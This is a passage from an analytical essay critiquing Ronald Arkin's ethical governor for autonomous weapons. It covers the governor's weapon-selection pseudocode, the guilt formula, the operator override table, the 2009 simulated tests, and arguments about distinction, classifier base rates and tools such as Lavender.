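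For a target of necessity 2, however, the table allows low damage, so the search stops at the bomb and never tries the missile that would have spared the family. The algorithm therefore finds the least harmful position for the strongest acceptable weapon, which can be much more harmful than the least harmful way to attack. A commander might defend this because the bomb is more than four times as likely to work. But the order in which the program tries the weapons determines how much extra risk to civilians it accepts for a better chance of success, and an operator looking at the constraints would never see that order.

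The 2009 version of the firing algorithm went straight from optimising proportionality to engaging the target, although according to the accompanying text, a failed search blocks the shot. The later overview by Arkin and colleagues adds this condition to the algorithm, so that the robot fires only if proportionality "can be achieved".

### Making the robot propose lawful actions

The governor is one of four parts of Arkin's architecture, and it acts after the robot has proposed to fire. Another part, ethical behavioural control, is meant to act earlier by building the constraints into each of the robot's behaviours. The reactive layer would then propose only permissible uses of force, and the governor would be a second check that rarely needs to step in.

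Arkin's team deliberately made the controller of the prototype's simulated aircraft try to attack every enemy it had identified, so that the governor would have something to block. The team expected that a robot for real use would also have the earlier safeguard, behavioural control. Arkin's final report to the Army lists videos of the governor, the ethical adaptor and the responsibility advisor, but none of behavioural control.

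### Guilt as a number

The ethical adaptor deals with harm that the governor failed to prevent. After each attack, the robot uses its own sensors, reports from troops on the ground and other intelligence to estimate the damage. It then compares this with the governor's estimate from before the shot. If the actual harm exceeds the prediction by more than a set threshold, the adaptor adds to a running total that Arkin's team called guilt. Criticism from an operator can also raise the total. The total changes what the robot may do, but Arkin and colleagues noted that the robot doesn't feel anything.

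The team adapted its formula from a psychological model, by Smits and De Boeck, of how likely a person is to feel guilty in a given situation. The guilt from one attack is

guilt = a × (σ₁n₁ + σ₂n₂ + σ₃n₃ + σ₄n₄ + c − θ)

The four values of n measure the harm, and the four values of σ (sigma) are their weights:

- n₁ is the number of friendly casualties, with infinite weight.
- n₂ is the number of civilian casualties, with a weight of 1.
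- n₃ is the extent to which civilian casualties exceed what the target's military necessity allows, with a weight of 50.
- n₄ is the same excess for damage to civilian buildings, with a weight of 25.

The operator supplies the term c, and θ (theta) is a threshold set for the robot before the mission. The factor a is 1 for missions of low necessity, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high, so the same harm produces less guilt on a more important mission.

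In the team's example, an unmanned helicopter drops a GBU bomb on an enemy unit after predicting no harm to civilians or their property. Ground forces then find two dead civilians, and the robot detects a badly damaged building. The team treated both harms as underestimated by one step, so n₃ and n₄ are both 1. With no friendly casualties and c and θ left out, the guilt is 0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75.

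The adaptor groups the robot's weapons by destructive power, and the most destructive group has the lowest guilt threshold. A guilt total of 57.75 is enough to disable the bombs, so the helicopter has to use Hellfire missiles against its next target. That attack also kills more civilians than the robot had estimated, and the total reaches the maximum of 100. The adaptor then disables every weapon. The helicopter can still do reconnaissance, but it cannot fire until an operator overrides the adaptor or people review the mission after the helicopter returns. The total never falls during a mission, so unless an operator intervenes, the adaptor can only disable more weapons.

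Most of the 57.75 points of guilt come from the robot's mistaken prediction, and only 1.5 come from the two deaths themselves. If the governor had predicted both deaths and allowed the attack anyway, the robot would have found no discrepancy and added no guilt. A human soldier may feel guilty about deaths he expected and judged to be justified, but the adaptor does not count such deaths, which the governor's table covers. Because friendly casualties have infinite weight, one dead comrade disarms the robot at once, while one dead civilian adds at most one point before any penalty for exceeding the prediction. The team stressed that the numbers are arbitrary placeholders. An army could easily change the weights, but the comparison with a prediction is part of the method.

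The design also includes a feature that the team had not implemented in the prototype. After the mission, the robot would review what had caused the guilt and might add new prohibitions to its own constraints. This reminded Allen of his idea for a machine that revises its principles, but it would have involved little bottom-up learning. In their paper on responsibility, Arkin and colleagues ruled out using machine learning in any of the ethical components if people could not inspect the results. They also wanted the constraints to change only between missions, with an explanation to the operator before the robot went out again.

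### A person has to accept responsibility

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that fully autonomous weapons are unethical because someone must be responsible if a war crime occurs, and it would be unjust to blame the commander for what the machine did. Arkin and colleagues replied that the problem is solvable if the system makes people explicitly accept responsibility before it can be used. Their system does this with a responsibility advisor, a program the operator must go through before a mission.

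The operator first enters his name, his military identity number and the date of his last training, which the program checks. He selects a mission that a commander has already approved. The program then shows him each obligation in plain language, one at a time, along with news reports of similar cases and the laws that applied to them. He must acknowledge each one before going on. Next he reviews any prohibitions that have changed since his training. Finally he types his name to accept responsibility, and the advisor sends the constraints to the governor.

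This creates a clear record of who approved what. It is weaker as an answer to Sparrow, because the screen doesn't show many of the ways the robot could go wrong. An operator can understand that the robot must attack convoys and still be unable to predict that it will mistake a line of ambulances for one. The designers also wanted the people who write the rules and those who translate them into code to accept responsibility for their part, which would cover some of these errors.

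The team tested the advisor by having an experimenter act as an inexperienced user. One of the two missions resembled video footage in which an American helicopter crew attacked men planting a bomb and was then ordered to kill one who was wounded. The advisor correctly displayed the obligations towards prisoners and the wounded. The team was still studying whether reading this text makes people more likely to obey the law.

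The advisor also manages overrides. The governor's decision is a variable called permission-to-fire, and the operator can reverse it in either direction:

| Governor's decision | Operator overrides? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do not fire | No | The robot cannot fire |
| Do not fire | Yes | The robot can fire |
| Fire | No | The robot can fire |
| Fire | Yes | The robot cannot fire |

One operator can stop a shot immediately from the console, as with an emergency stop. Firing against the governor's decision requires two people, ideally the operator and his immediate superior, to send separate coded authorisations. The program shows them every constraint that firing would break, and they have to tick each one. It then reports the override to higher authorities. The designers also wanted a record to go to legal counsel in the US military and to international authorities. From that point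 the robot counts as an extension of the soldier, who takes full responsibility for its actions.

The table follows an exclusive OR, meaning the robot can fire only if exactly one of the two inputs favours firing. This causes a problem when the override is used as an emergency stop. Suppose an operator reaches for the override because a man is surrendering, but the governor withdraws its permission a moment earlier for the same reason. By the table alone, the override would then allow the shot the operator wanted to prevent. The two-person rule guards against this, but a separate stop command that can only mean "do not fire" would avoid the problem altogether.

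Arkin, Wagner and Duncan based the case for an override on Walzer's view that a statesman might have to break the laws of war in the face of imminent catastrophe and bear the guilt for it. They generally advised against using one, and thought it may be wise to leave the override for firing out of the design so that the system could err only on the side of holding fire. That would remove one way for people to make the robot break the law, but it wouldn't correct a wrong classification or a map that omits a hospital.

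## What did the 2009 demonstration show?

Arkin's Army grant was $300,000 over three years, and according to the magazine Communications of the ACM, the third year was for building and testing the prototype. His team ran the tests in MissionLab, his laboratory's software for planning robot missions. MissionLab can control real robots, according to Arkin's project page, but these tests used a simulated aircraft. The team tried various situations and described two in detail. In the first, the governor stopped an attack on enemy fighters at a funeral. In the second, it allowed a strike on a convoy near a hospital and an apartment building, and chose where the bomb would land.

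### The simulated mission

Both tests used the same mission, in which a drone flies a set route with orders to attack groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks. It may attack only inside two "kill zones", areas commanders have approved in advance. The first zone contains a cemetery, and the second contains the hospital and the apartment building. The drone carries four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs, and its controller proposes an attack on every enemy it has identified.

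The area contained no known high-priority targets, so the team gave these groups a military necessity of 2 out of 5. At that score, the governor's table allows at most low collateral damage. The program had many constraints, but the team published only three that mattered in these tests. One forbids attacks outside the mission's boundaries, and the other two protect cultural property and civilian hospitals.

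### The funeral

When the aircraft finds the fighters in the cemetery, the evidence generator records that the target is in a kill zone, has been classified with enough certainty, is a group of soldiers, and is near a cultural landmark. The program tests the prohibitions first. Both parts of the cultural-property condition are true, so the governor blocks the attack and reports the constraint to the planning layer, which can inform the human commander. The program never reaches the obligation to attack groups of soldiers or the search for a weapon.

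The team modelled this scene loosely on a real event. In July 2006 an American drone photographed a group of Taliban standing in rows in southern Afghanistan. After the picture reached the press that September, the military acknowledged that it had considered bombing the group, which it put at more than 100 people. CBS News' *U.S. To Probe Leaked Photo Of Taliban* reported that officers had watched the men for some time and concluded that they were in a cemetery, probably burying fighters killed earlier that day. The military did not say why it held fire. NBC News' *U.S. passes up chance to strike Taliban* put the number at 190 and reported that intelligence officers blamed rules of engagement that prohibited targeting a cemetery.

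The officers in 2006 had to work out from grainy pictures that they were looking at a cemetery and a funeral. The simulation's data already included the cemetery, so the test covered the easier half of the decision, applying the rule once the facts were known.

According to NBC News, commanders could waive their rule if a target was valuable enough. That June they had bombed a house to kill Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq, without knowing who else was inside, and three women died with him. The governor's rule has no such exception. It comes from the laws of war, not the rules of engagement, so a commander cannot change it for one mission. Only the two-person override could release the weapon.

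The funeral is also an odd choice of evidence for Arkin's hypothesis that robots could behave better than soldiers, because the soldiers made a good decision by holding their fire and the governor only matched it. A better test would be a case in which people fired unlawfully and the governor would have stopped them. Arkin and colleagues had such a case in the video of the helicopter crew ordered to kill a wounded man, but they reported using it to test the responsibility advisor, which instructs the operator before a mission and doesn't block shots.

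### The same mourners, down the road

Suppose the funeral ends and the men walk down the road towards a village, still inside the kill zone. Once they are far enough from the cemetery, the evidence generator no longer posts the assertion about a cultural landmark. The prohibition is then false, the obligation to attack groups of enemy soldiers is true, and the program starts looking for a weapon. The governor would allow an attack it blocked a few minutes earlier, because the coded rule protects the place rather than the funeral.

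That may accurately reflect the real rule. Jack Jacobs, a retired Army colonel, said at the time that the rules of engagement generally prohibited attacks on religious sites but did not rule out attacking a religious gathering. The military said only that it had decided not to strike "at that specific location and time". An army may lawfully choose to attack fighters walking along a road.

A funeral, however, brings together relatives, neighbours and children wherever it takes place. The governor has no constraint that protects people because they are mourners. It counts them only in its estimate of collateral damage, so their protection depends on the score someone has given the target.

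American drones attacked a real funeral in Pakistan in the year of the demonstration, on 23 June according to the blog emptywheel. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Obama Terror Drones* reports that the CIA killed the Taliban commander Khwaz Wali Mehsud partly in the hope of drawing out the movement's leader, Baitullah Mehsud. Up to 5,000 people, including many civilians, came to Khwaz Wali's burial that afternoon, and a second strike killed up to 83 of them. As many as 45 of the dead were civilians, reportedly including ten children.

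Disturbingly, the published rules could permit a strike in this case. Suppose the robot classifies everyone in the crowd correctly, the burial ground is not on its list of landmarks, and the mission includes an obligation to attack the leader. If the leader has a necessity score of 2, the table allows only low damage, which 45 expected civilian deaths would surely exceed. At a score of 5, the table allows high damage, so the governor would permit the strike. The team invented the table for its tests and never proposed it for real use, but the example shows how much the outcome depends on one number.

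### The convoy

In the second test, the aircraft identifies an enemy convoy in the other kill zone. A hospital stands a short distance to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north, and a stationary taxi to the south. The controller proposes an attack, and the governor finds that it breaks no prohibition. This is surprising, because the team described the hospital as close to the convoy, and the governor had forbidden an attack on the fighters at the funeral because they were close to a cemetery.

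There are two possible explanations. The hospital constraint may apply only if the weapon would damage the hospital, or the distance that counts as "close" may be shorter than the distance between the hospital and the convoy. The team published the logical form of the cultural-property rule but not of the hospital rule, so readers cannot tell which is right. If the first is correct, the program keeps a wider space around a cemetery than around a hospital.

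Next, the program finds a true obligation to engage enemy convoys and begins searching for a weapon and a release position. It starts with the GBU-12, the most effective weapon on board, and rejects any position from which the bomb would damage the hospital, since that would break a prohibition. No constraint protects the apartment building, but the program also rejects positions that would damage it, because a target of this importance does not justify so much harm. If every effective position damaged the building and the target had a score of 5, the damage would be acceptable under the table.

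The program finds a position from which the bomb damages neither building. But no effective position is completely safe for civilians, and a bomb dropped at the chosen one may kill the people in the taxi. The governor permits the strike because the table allows low damage.

The team didn't publish the distances in this scene, but its weapon figures allow a rough check. The GBU-12 has to land within 1,000 feet of the convoy to destroy it, and the table counts civilians as being at risk up to 2,000 feet from the explosion. Suppose the hospital is due west of the convoy and the apartment building due north, both at the same distance d. The safest place for the bomb is then 1,000 feet to the south-east. From there, the distance to each building is

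√(d² + 1,414d + 1,000,000)

This reaches 2,000 feet only when d is about 1,165 feet (355 metres). If the buildings are closer, some of the people inside will be within the civilian radius of any bomb that hits the convoy.

It is hard to see how 355 metres could be "a short distance" in a crowded town, so the program may have treated people indoors as safe if the blast left their building standing. The team's explanation that the area of structural damage must not include the apartment building suggests this, as that area extends only 500 feet from the explosion. The choice between the 500-foot and 2,000-foot radius could matter more to the residents than any of the coded laws.

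### The missile that stayed on the aircraft

The laws of war include a duty of precaution in attack, in addition to distinction and proportionality. Human Rights Watch summarises it as a duty to take constant care to spare civilians, and to take precautions to avoid or at least minimise incidental harm to them. Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol of 1977 requires every feasible precaution in the choice of weapons and methods. An attack can therefore be proportionate and still illegal, for example if a commander uses a large bomb when he knows that a smaller one would achieve the same aim and spare nearby civilians.

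The aircraft in the test also carried Hellfire missiles, which have a civilian radius of 20 feet in the team's table. A missile would have spared the people in the taxi unless the taxi was almost touching the convoy. But the search in the published pseudocode stops at the first acceptable weapon, as in the farmhouse example, so at necessity 2 the program never tried the missile. At necessity 1 it would have moved on to the Hellfire, so the people in the taxi would have been safer if the convoy had been less important.

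A commander could defend choosing the bomb. The aircraft carried four Hellfires, and if each had an independent 20% chance of destroying the convoy, firing all four would succeed 59% of the time, against 90% for one bomb. A commander might reasonably consider 59% too low, or expect a convoy that survived the first missile to drive to the hospital for cover. The requirement to take feasible precautions does not obviously include accepting a much greater risk of failure.

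The algorithm doesn't make this comparison. If the Hellfire had an 89% chance of success, the program would still drop the bomb. A programmer could fix this by having the program find the best position for every weapon and compare the results, but somebody would then have to decide how much effectiveness to give up for each civilian spared.

This reading is based on the pseudocode, and the team's actual program may have been more careful. The team wrote of the convoy test that the program selects an effective and humane weapon, and the pseudocode lists the target, its necessity and the setting as factors in the first choice. Still, the reported outcome fits the simpler reading, since the program released a bomb that could kill the people in the taxi while the aircraft was carrying four missiles.

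The search also doesn't consider waiting, though a taxi may drive away after a few minutes and a convoy usually moves on. Waiting is one of the easiest precautions for an attacker, especially when the aircraft has no crew to tire or endanger. The officers who spared the funeral could still attack the same men later. The governor rechecks every new proposal, but once one passes, the aircraft fires, even if a short delay would have saved everyone nearby.

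*Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a later paper by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, treats the principle of double intention as an ethical bonus on top of legal compliance. It proposes a score in which a number shows how well a weapon follows the law and a letter A shows that it also intentionally reduces civilian harm. But minimising civilian harm where feasible is already a legal duty, so a weapon that ignored it would not deserve a passing number. Walzer does ask for more than the law in one respect, because he wants soldiers to accept extra risk for the sake of civilians.

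### What the tests left out

The team assumed accurate target discrimination, so the simulated aircraft didn't need to recognise anything from real sensor data. Arkin and colleagues later described such discrimination as beyond the state of the art in most situations, though they expected machines to surpass people at it eventually. In both published tests, the governor receives the correct label for the fighters with enough certainty.

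Every check the governor makes after a target is labelled depends on that label, so a wrong label can lead it to allow an attack on civilians. *The Compliance Trap* (Holder, 2022) examines a 2010 American air strike in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, that killed as many as 23 civilians. The Americans believed that three vehicles were carrying Taliban towards a special forces team. If the governor were given the same wrong label, in a kill zone with no landmark nearby, the obligation to engage convoys would apply and none of the prohibitions would. The program would record the passengers as enemy fighters, estimate civilian casualties at zero, and allow the bomb even at necessity 1.

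The tests also didn't include a gap in the map, and the team's paper doesn't explain what the program does when an assertion is missing. It could treat the missing statement as false or as unknown. In the second case, the firing condition would not be true, so the aircraft would hold fire. The two readings lead to different results in the team's own scenarios:

| What the data leave out | If missing means false | If missing means unknown |
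| --- | --- | --- |
| The cemetery | The governor allows an attack on the funeral | The governor blocks the attack |
| The hospital | The bomb may land where it damages the hospital | The governor blocks the strike |
| The taxi | The program expects no deaths there | The program expects no deaths there |

The first reading is more likely. The team's example assertions are all positive, such as "target is a muster", and none states that there is no hospital nearby. The prototype's interpreter was also written in Lisp, which uses the same value for "false" and for an empty list, so a search that finds nothing naturally returns "false". Neither clue is conclusive. In the paper on the responsibility advisor, Arkin and colleagues mention a "closed world assumption", logicians' term for treating whatever is not known to be true as false. But they use it to argue that people can inspect everything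 the robot believes, which doesn't settle how the governor handles an incomplete map.

The second reading is safer, but the robot could fire only where somebody had confirmed that there were no hospitals, cemeteries, museums or other protected places. An army would therefore have to survey each kill zone before the mission and keep the survey up to date. That might be practical for a small area in a war between states, but much less so for a patrol over unfamiliar villages.

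Even the cautious reading doesn't protect the people in the taxi if the sensors miss it. The program represents a hospital as a statement that can be true, false or unknown, whereas for civilians it also uses a number of expected casualties. If the sensors miss a taxi, the program adds zero to that number without recording that the zero comes from missing information. To close this gap, the program would need a measure of how thoroughly the robot had searched the area around the target, which the published design does not include.

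Arkin's team simulated one kind of mistake in the helicopter test of the ethical adaptor, where the attacks did more damage than the robot had predicted. But the adaptor responds only after an attack has done harm, and the test did not measure how often the governor would make such a mistake.

Nobody in the simulation tried to deceive the governor either. An enemy who knows that the robot will never fire near a cemetery can hold his meetings in one. Defence officials told reporters in 2006 that they would not promise to avoid religious and other civilian sites, because militants often sought cover there. In 2004, guerrillas had fought American troops from the graves and tunnels of the cemetery at Najaf in Iraq. There, the governor's cultural-property rule would have blocked every shot, including one at a gunman who was firing on American soldiers. According to NBC News, the military kept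 its rules of engagement secret partly because an enemy who learned them could change his tactics. But Arkin's case for coded rules depends on people being able to read and check them, and an army would have to allow that without revealing the rules to the enemy.

The published tests give no error rate. The team chose the scenarios to show the governor at work, so they are not a random sample of the situations a robot would meet in war. Even if they were, two successes in two tests would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 78%, at 95% confidence. To show that the governor fails less than once in a thousand cases, the team would need about 3,000 varied tests without a failure. To show that the robot does better than human soldiers, the team would also need the soldiers' failure rate in the same situations.

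The 2009 demonstration was meant to test whether the governor was feasible, and Arkin and colleagues called the wider research "proof of concept only". By that standard it succeeded, because the program applied written constraints to proposed attacks, blocked one, altered another and could identify the rule responsible.

In later work funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, Arkin and colleagues reuse the scene with the convoy, hospital, apartment building and taxi. They plan to simulate many variants of it and score a weapon's behaviour in each, taking into account how hard the case is. A military lawyer would define the minimum for legal compliance. This could finally produce error rates, including for when the sensors are wrong, although the rates would be only as realistic as the simulator. Their paper describes the method but reports no results.

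## Can the governor know who may be attacked?

The governor applies its rules to whatever labels it receives, and Arkin's team expected engineers to make those labels accurate eventually. Noel Sharkey, a professor of AI and robotics at Sheffield, thought engineers might never succeed.

### Sharkey's objection

In 2009, the year of the demonstration, Sharkey argued in *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality* that robot weapons could not tell combatants from non-combatants. He made the case more fully in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), where he called the governor a "back-end system". It has no sensors, so it depends on information from other systems that nobody had yet built. He also wrote that it has no inference engine. This is wrong about the prototype, whose interpreter draws conclusions from the evidence it receives. However, the interpreter cannot check whether that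 evidence is true.

According to Sharkey, robots lack three things they would need to obey the principle of distinction. One is adequate sensing. He wrote that cameras, lasers and heat sensors might show that something is a human being, but not much more, and that British teenagers were already defeating surveillance cameras by wearing hooded jackets.

Robots also lack a usable definition of a civilian. A computer can carry out any procedure written in enough detail, but the laws of war do not describe civilians in such detail. The 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense, and the 1977 Protocol defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant.

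Finally, robots do not understand what is happening around them. A soldier who sees men running towards a collapsed house with a long object may realise that they are bringing a ladder. Sharkey expected machines to manage some visual discrimination in narrow conditions within fifty years, but he suspected that no computer could ever match human judgement in such situations. He conceded that an unforeseen breakthrough might prove him wrong.

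The argument about sensing has weakened the most. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), a reply to critics of autonomous weapons, argues that machines can already recognise an enemy uniform about as well as a soldier can. But this helps only where fighters wear uniforms, and better cameras do not provide the missing definition of who may be attacked.

### The farmer who fights at night

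The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) tried to clarify the law after five meetings of legal experts between 2003 and 2008. Under the treaties, civilians have protection from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities", but no treaty defines a direct part. The ICRC's *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009) proposes that an act counts only if it meets all of these conditions:

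- It is likely to harm one side's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects.
- It causes this harm directly, or is an integral part of an operation that does.
- Its purpose is to support one side in the conflict by harming the other.

A programmer could write this in one line of the governor's logic by joining three statements with "and". Finding out whether the statements are true is much harder. For example, refugees who block a road and hold up an army are not taking part in hostilities, but villagers who block the same road to help insurgents escape are. The two crowds may look identical from the air. Someone who loads bombs onto a plane for a particular attack is taking a direct part, even if the plane leaves the next day, but someone who moves the same bombs from a factory to a warehouse is not.

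A farmer who fights at night is even harder to classify. Under the ICRC's guidance, if he belongs to an organised armed group and regularly fights for it, the other side may attack him at any time, including while he is ploughing. If he only joins an occasional ambush, he loses his protection from attack when he sets out and regains it once he has put away his rifle and gone back to work. He can lose and regain it many times, which lawyers call the "revolving door" of civilian protection.

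Two men may therefore be ploughing neighbouring fields in the same clothes, and the law may allow an attack on one but not the other. Neither a soldier nor a robot could see the difference by watching them, because it depends on what each man has done at other times and for whom. Both would need intelligence about the men's lives, and the governor would have to accept that intelligence as given.

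The guidance is not meant to be applied mechanically. For example, whether a person is on his way to or from an attack "depends on a multitude of situational factors" that the ICRC did not think anyone could fully describe in the abstract. This is close to Sharkey's point about definitions. But the guidance does give a clear rule that a programmer can write, which is that in doubtful cases the person is presumed to be protected.

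The guidance does not bind states, and the ICRC presents it as its own view of existing law. *Totality of the Circumstances* (Krebsbach, 2017) contrasts it with the approach in the US Defense Department's Law of War Manual. A governor that followed the manual and one that followed the guidance might therefore treat the same farmer differently, even with identical information about him.

### Surrender and wounds

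Surrender is easier to program than one might expect, because the 1977 Protocol protects a fighter who "clearly expresses" an intention to surrender. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* points out that the enemy has to signal this intention, for example by laying down his weapon and raising his hands, or by showing a white flag, so an attacker does not have to guess what he is thinking. The article reports that some autonomous systems can already recognise such signals.

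*International Governance of Autonomous Military Robots*, which Arkin co-wrote with Marchant, Allenby and others, describes an early case of soldiers surrendering to a drone. During the 1991 Gulf War, an unarmed American drone flew towards Faylaka Island to assess the damage from a battleship's guns. Several Iraqi soldiers raised makeshift white flags at it and so avoided another bombardment. The case shows that people will try to surrender to a machine, but it doesn't show that a machine can accept a surrender, because the drone had human operators who could interpret the flags.

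Wounds are harder to judge. The law protects a fighter whose wounds leave him unable to defend himself, if the attacker should recognise this. A badly wounded man who keeps shooting is still a lawful target. A man lying motionless may be dead, unconscious or waiting to attack anyone who comes closer.

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that the law judges attackers by the information reasonably available to them. An infantryman clearing a trench can hear a man screaming and look at him before firing, but a pilot strafing the trench cannot, so the law requires less of the pilot. By this reasoning, a weapon with poor sensors is not illegal in itself, although commanders cannot lawfully use it everywhere.

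That seems a fair account of the law, but it does little to support Arkin's case, because he wanted robots to behave better than soldiers. A robot that clears a trench replaces an infantryman, so it should be compared with one. The argument also has the awkward implication that an army would face a lower standard for each shot if it fitted cheaper sensors. The duty to take feasible precautions should limit this, but it is unclear how far.

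### Ten fighters among a thousand people

Even a classifier that is usually right can be wrong about most of the people it flags as fighters. Suppose 10 of a town's 1,000 inhabitants are fighters who wear ordinary clothes, and a robot's classifier correctly identifies 95% of fighters and 95% of civilians. On average, it flags 9.5 of the 10 fighters and 49.5 of the 990 civilians. Only about 16% of the 59 people it flags are fighters.

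This happens because fighters are rare in the town. The same classifier would do much better in a place where they are common:

| Share of fighters among the people present | Share of fighters among the people flagged |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 1% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

Greater accuracy on civilians helps a great deal. If the classifier were right about 99.9% of civilians and still caught 95% of fighters, it would flag about one civilian along with the 9.5 fighters, so 91% of the people it flagged would be fighters. But engineers usually cannot improve one figure without lowering the other, unless they have better data or a better classifier. If reaching 99.9% on civilians meant catching only 4 of the 10 fighters, 80% of the people flagged would be fighters.

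The governor guards against such mistakes by blocking a shot if the classifier's certainty λ is below the threshold τ. This works only if the certainty is well calibrated, meaning that 95% of the people who receive a certainty of 0.95 are fighters. Calibration depends on where the classifier is used. Suppose the engineers tested it on images in which half the people were fighters, and 95% of the people it flagged were fighters. In that test, a reported certainty of 0.95 was accurate. In the town, the classifier still reports 0.95 for everyone it flags, so all 59 meet a threshold of 0.95, although only 16% of them are fighters.

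The correction is simple if one knows how common fighters are. For a classifier calibrated on an even mix of fighters and civilians, the true odds that a person is a fighter are

[λ / (1 − λ)] × [number of fighters / number of civilians]

In the town, the second factor is 10/990, or 1/99. If the classifier reports 0.99, the first factor is 99 and the product is 1, so the person is as likely to be a civilian as a fighter. To be 95% sure that the person is a fighter, an army would have to raise the threshold to about 0.9995. But armies fighting insurgents often do not know how many fighters a town holds, and the proportion may change within an hour when a market opens.

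The same evidence can also mean different things at different times. Farm workers carry long tools, so a classifier that has learned to associate long objects with rifles will make more mistakes at harvest time than it did in tests. Adjusting for the number of fighters does not correct this. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* objects that critics treat the reliability of these weapons as a simple measure. The objection is sound, but it applies equally to a manufacturer who advertises 95% accuracy without saying where the weapon achieves it.

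The governor's repeated checks help a man who surrenders, but they can endanger a civilian, because the robot fires as soon as one proposal passes. If the robot had an independent 5% chance of mislabeling a civilian each time it examined him, the chance of at least one wrong label in ten examinations would be 40%. The true figure would be lower because real errors are not independent, since a hoe that looks like a rifle once will often look like one again. Requiring several consistent results before firing would still be safer.

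### Scores for people in Gaza

Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) assessed four digital tools the Israeli military was using in Gaza. One tracked mobile phones to monitor the evacuation of Palestinians from the north. The Gospel generated lists of buildings to attack, and Lavender rated people by their suspected links to armed groups. Responsible Statecraft reported that Lavender gave every Gazan a score from 1 to 100, and that soldiers entered its results into the fourth tool, Where's Daddy, which alerted them when an alleged militant had returned home.

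By these accounts, the tools are decision aids rather than autonomous weapons, because people still approve and launch the attacks. Their use in Gaza is therefore evidence about machine classification, and only indirectly about autonomous weapons.

How much the people check is in dispute. In a statement quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), the Israeli military describes a database for cross-referencing intelligence and denies that it is a list of confirmed operatives whom soldiers may attack. Sylvia (2025) cites media reports of human checks that lasted less than a minute, and adds that outsiders cannot establish exactly what the systems do because the military has not let them examine the systems. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* (2024) states that the military had not answered the detailed questions the organisation sent that May.

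The Lieber Institute's *Israel's Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology* repeats a reported error rate of 10% for Lavender, and infers that the system may have misidentified thousands of civilians as members of Hamas. That estimate makes more sense if 10% of the people Lavender flagged were civilians. If it had flagged 10% of all civilians, in a population of about two million, the number would be around 200,000. The 10% figure also means little without knowing how anyone determined which of the flagged people were civilians.

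Lavender rates people's affiliation with an armed group, so even a correct rating might not show whether a person may lawfully be attacked. Under the ICRC's guidance, a person counts as a member of such a group only if his continuous function is to take a direct part in the fighting. An administrator in a political movement that also has an armed wing may have links to the fighters and still be a civilian.

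If an army connected such a score to an ethical governor, the score would replace λ. The governor could still stop an attack on a hospital, but it could not check the score. An officer with less than a minute to decide is in much the same position, because he can compare the target with the rules but cannot review the evidence for the label.

### What it would cost to avoid the errors

A robot could hold its fire when it is unsure, as Arkin hoped it would. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* recommends similar restraint where fighters wear no uniforms. The attacker should treat everyone as a civilian until they join the violence. In most cases this means checking whether a person is armed and where they are pointing the weapon, which the article describes as a task for object recognition.

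The test of armed behaviour would let some lawful targets escape. The article acknowledges that lookouts, people who direct mortar fire by telephone and people who plant roadside bombs can be hard to detect. The soldiers whom the robot was supposed to support would face much of the resulting danger. The test also does not always protect civilians. Under the ICRC's guidance, a man who shoots at soldiers to stop them from looting his home or raping his family is acting in self-defence and keeps his protection from attack. But a robot on the soldiers' side would detect an armed man aiming at its own troops and could treat him as a lawful target.

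To hold fire, the system must also detect its own uncertainty. In the town, the classifier reports a certainty of 0.95 for about 50 civilians, so nothing would make the robot wait.

An army could instead use robots only where there are almost no civilians. On a stretch of front with 990 soldiers and 10 civilians, the 95% classifier would flag about 941 people, of whom on average 0.5 would be civilians. Where the army uses the weapon therefore matters more than a large improvement in the classifier. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow accepts that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted domains is stronger than critics have acknowledged, but he argues that even there such targeting fails to respect the enemy's humanity.

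This restriction rules out most towns and insurgencies, as Arkin accepted. Somebody also has to check that the civilians have left and not come back. At the front, many of the people the robot must not shoot are wounded or surrendering soldiers, and a classifier that only separates soldiers from civilians does not protect them.

A narrower option is to attack only weapons and vehicles. According to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, most autonomous weapons in use or development are limited to such targets, and a warship or a fighter jet is much easier to identify than an insurgent. The article also mentions broad use of increasingly autonomous systems in the war between Russia and Ukraine, but gives no error rates. "Increasingly autonomous" can describe a weapon that finds and selects a tank by itself, but also a drone that only steers itself towards a tank its pilot has already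 chosen.

Identifying an object may not be enough to establish that it is a lawful target. Sharkey's example is the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition that dives on radars it does not recognise as friendly. It cannot distinguish a radar that belongs to an anti-aircraft battery from one on the roof of a school. The 2025 article itself notes that an anti-tank weapon might attack civilian construction vehicles. Insurgents also often travel in ordinary cars and trucks, and the Americans believed that the three vehicles they bombed in Uruzgan were carrying insurgents.

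*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* goes further and argues that a commander may use a machine that mistakes some civilians for soldiers. Suppose an enemy headquarters contains five to ten civilians, such as cleaners and secretaries. A bomb would kill everyone inside. A small armed drone would kill the soldiers and perhaps three to five of the civilians, because it mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. The article reasons that if the bomb would be lawful, the commander must use the drone instead, since it achieves the same military aim with fewer civilian deaths. It denies that the drone attacks the cleaners in the legal sense, because the commander directed it at the headquarters and a machine cannot carry out an attack of its own.

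This is persuasive for a building that is already a lawful target. But if an army sends the drone over a village to look for fighters, the commander has no headquarters to aim at. Each person the drone selects is the target, so if it mislabels a civilian as a fighter, it kills that civilian as the target of the attack rather than as an incidental casualty. Arkin's governor was meant to check these individual decisions.

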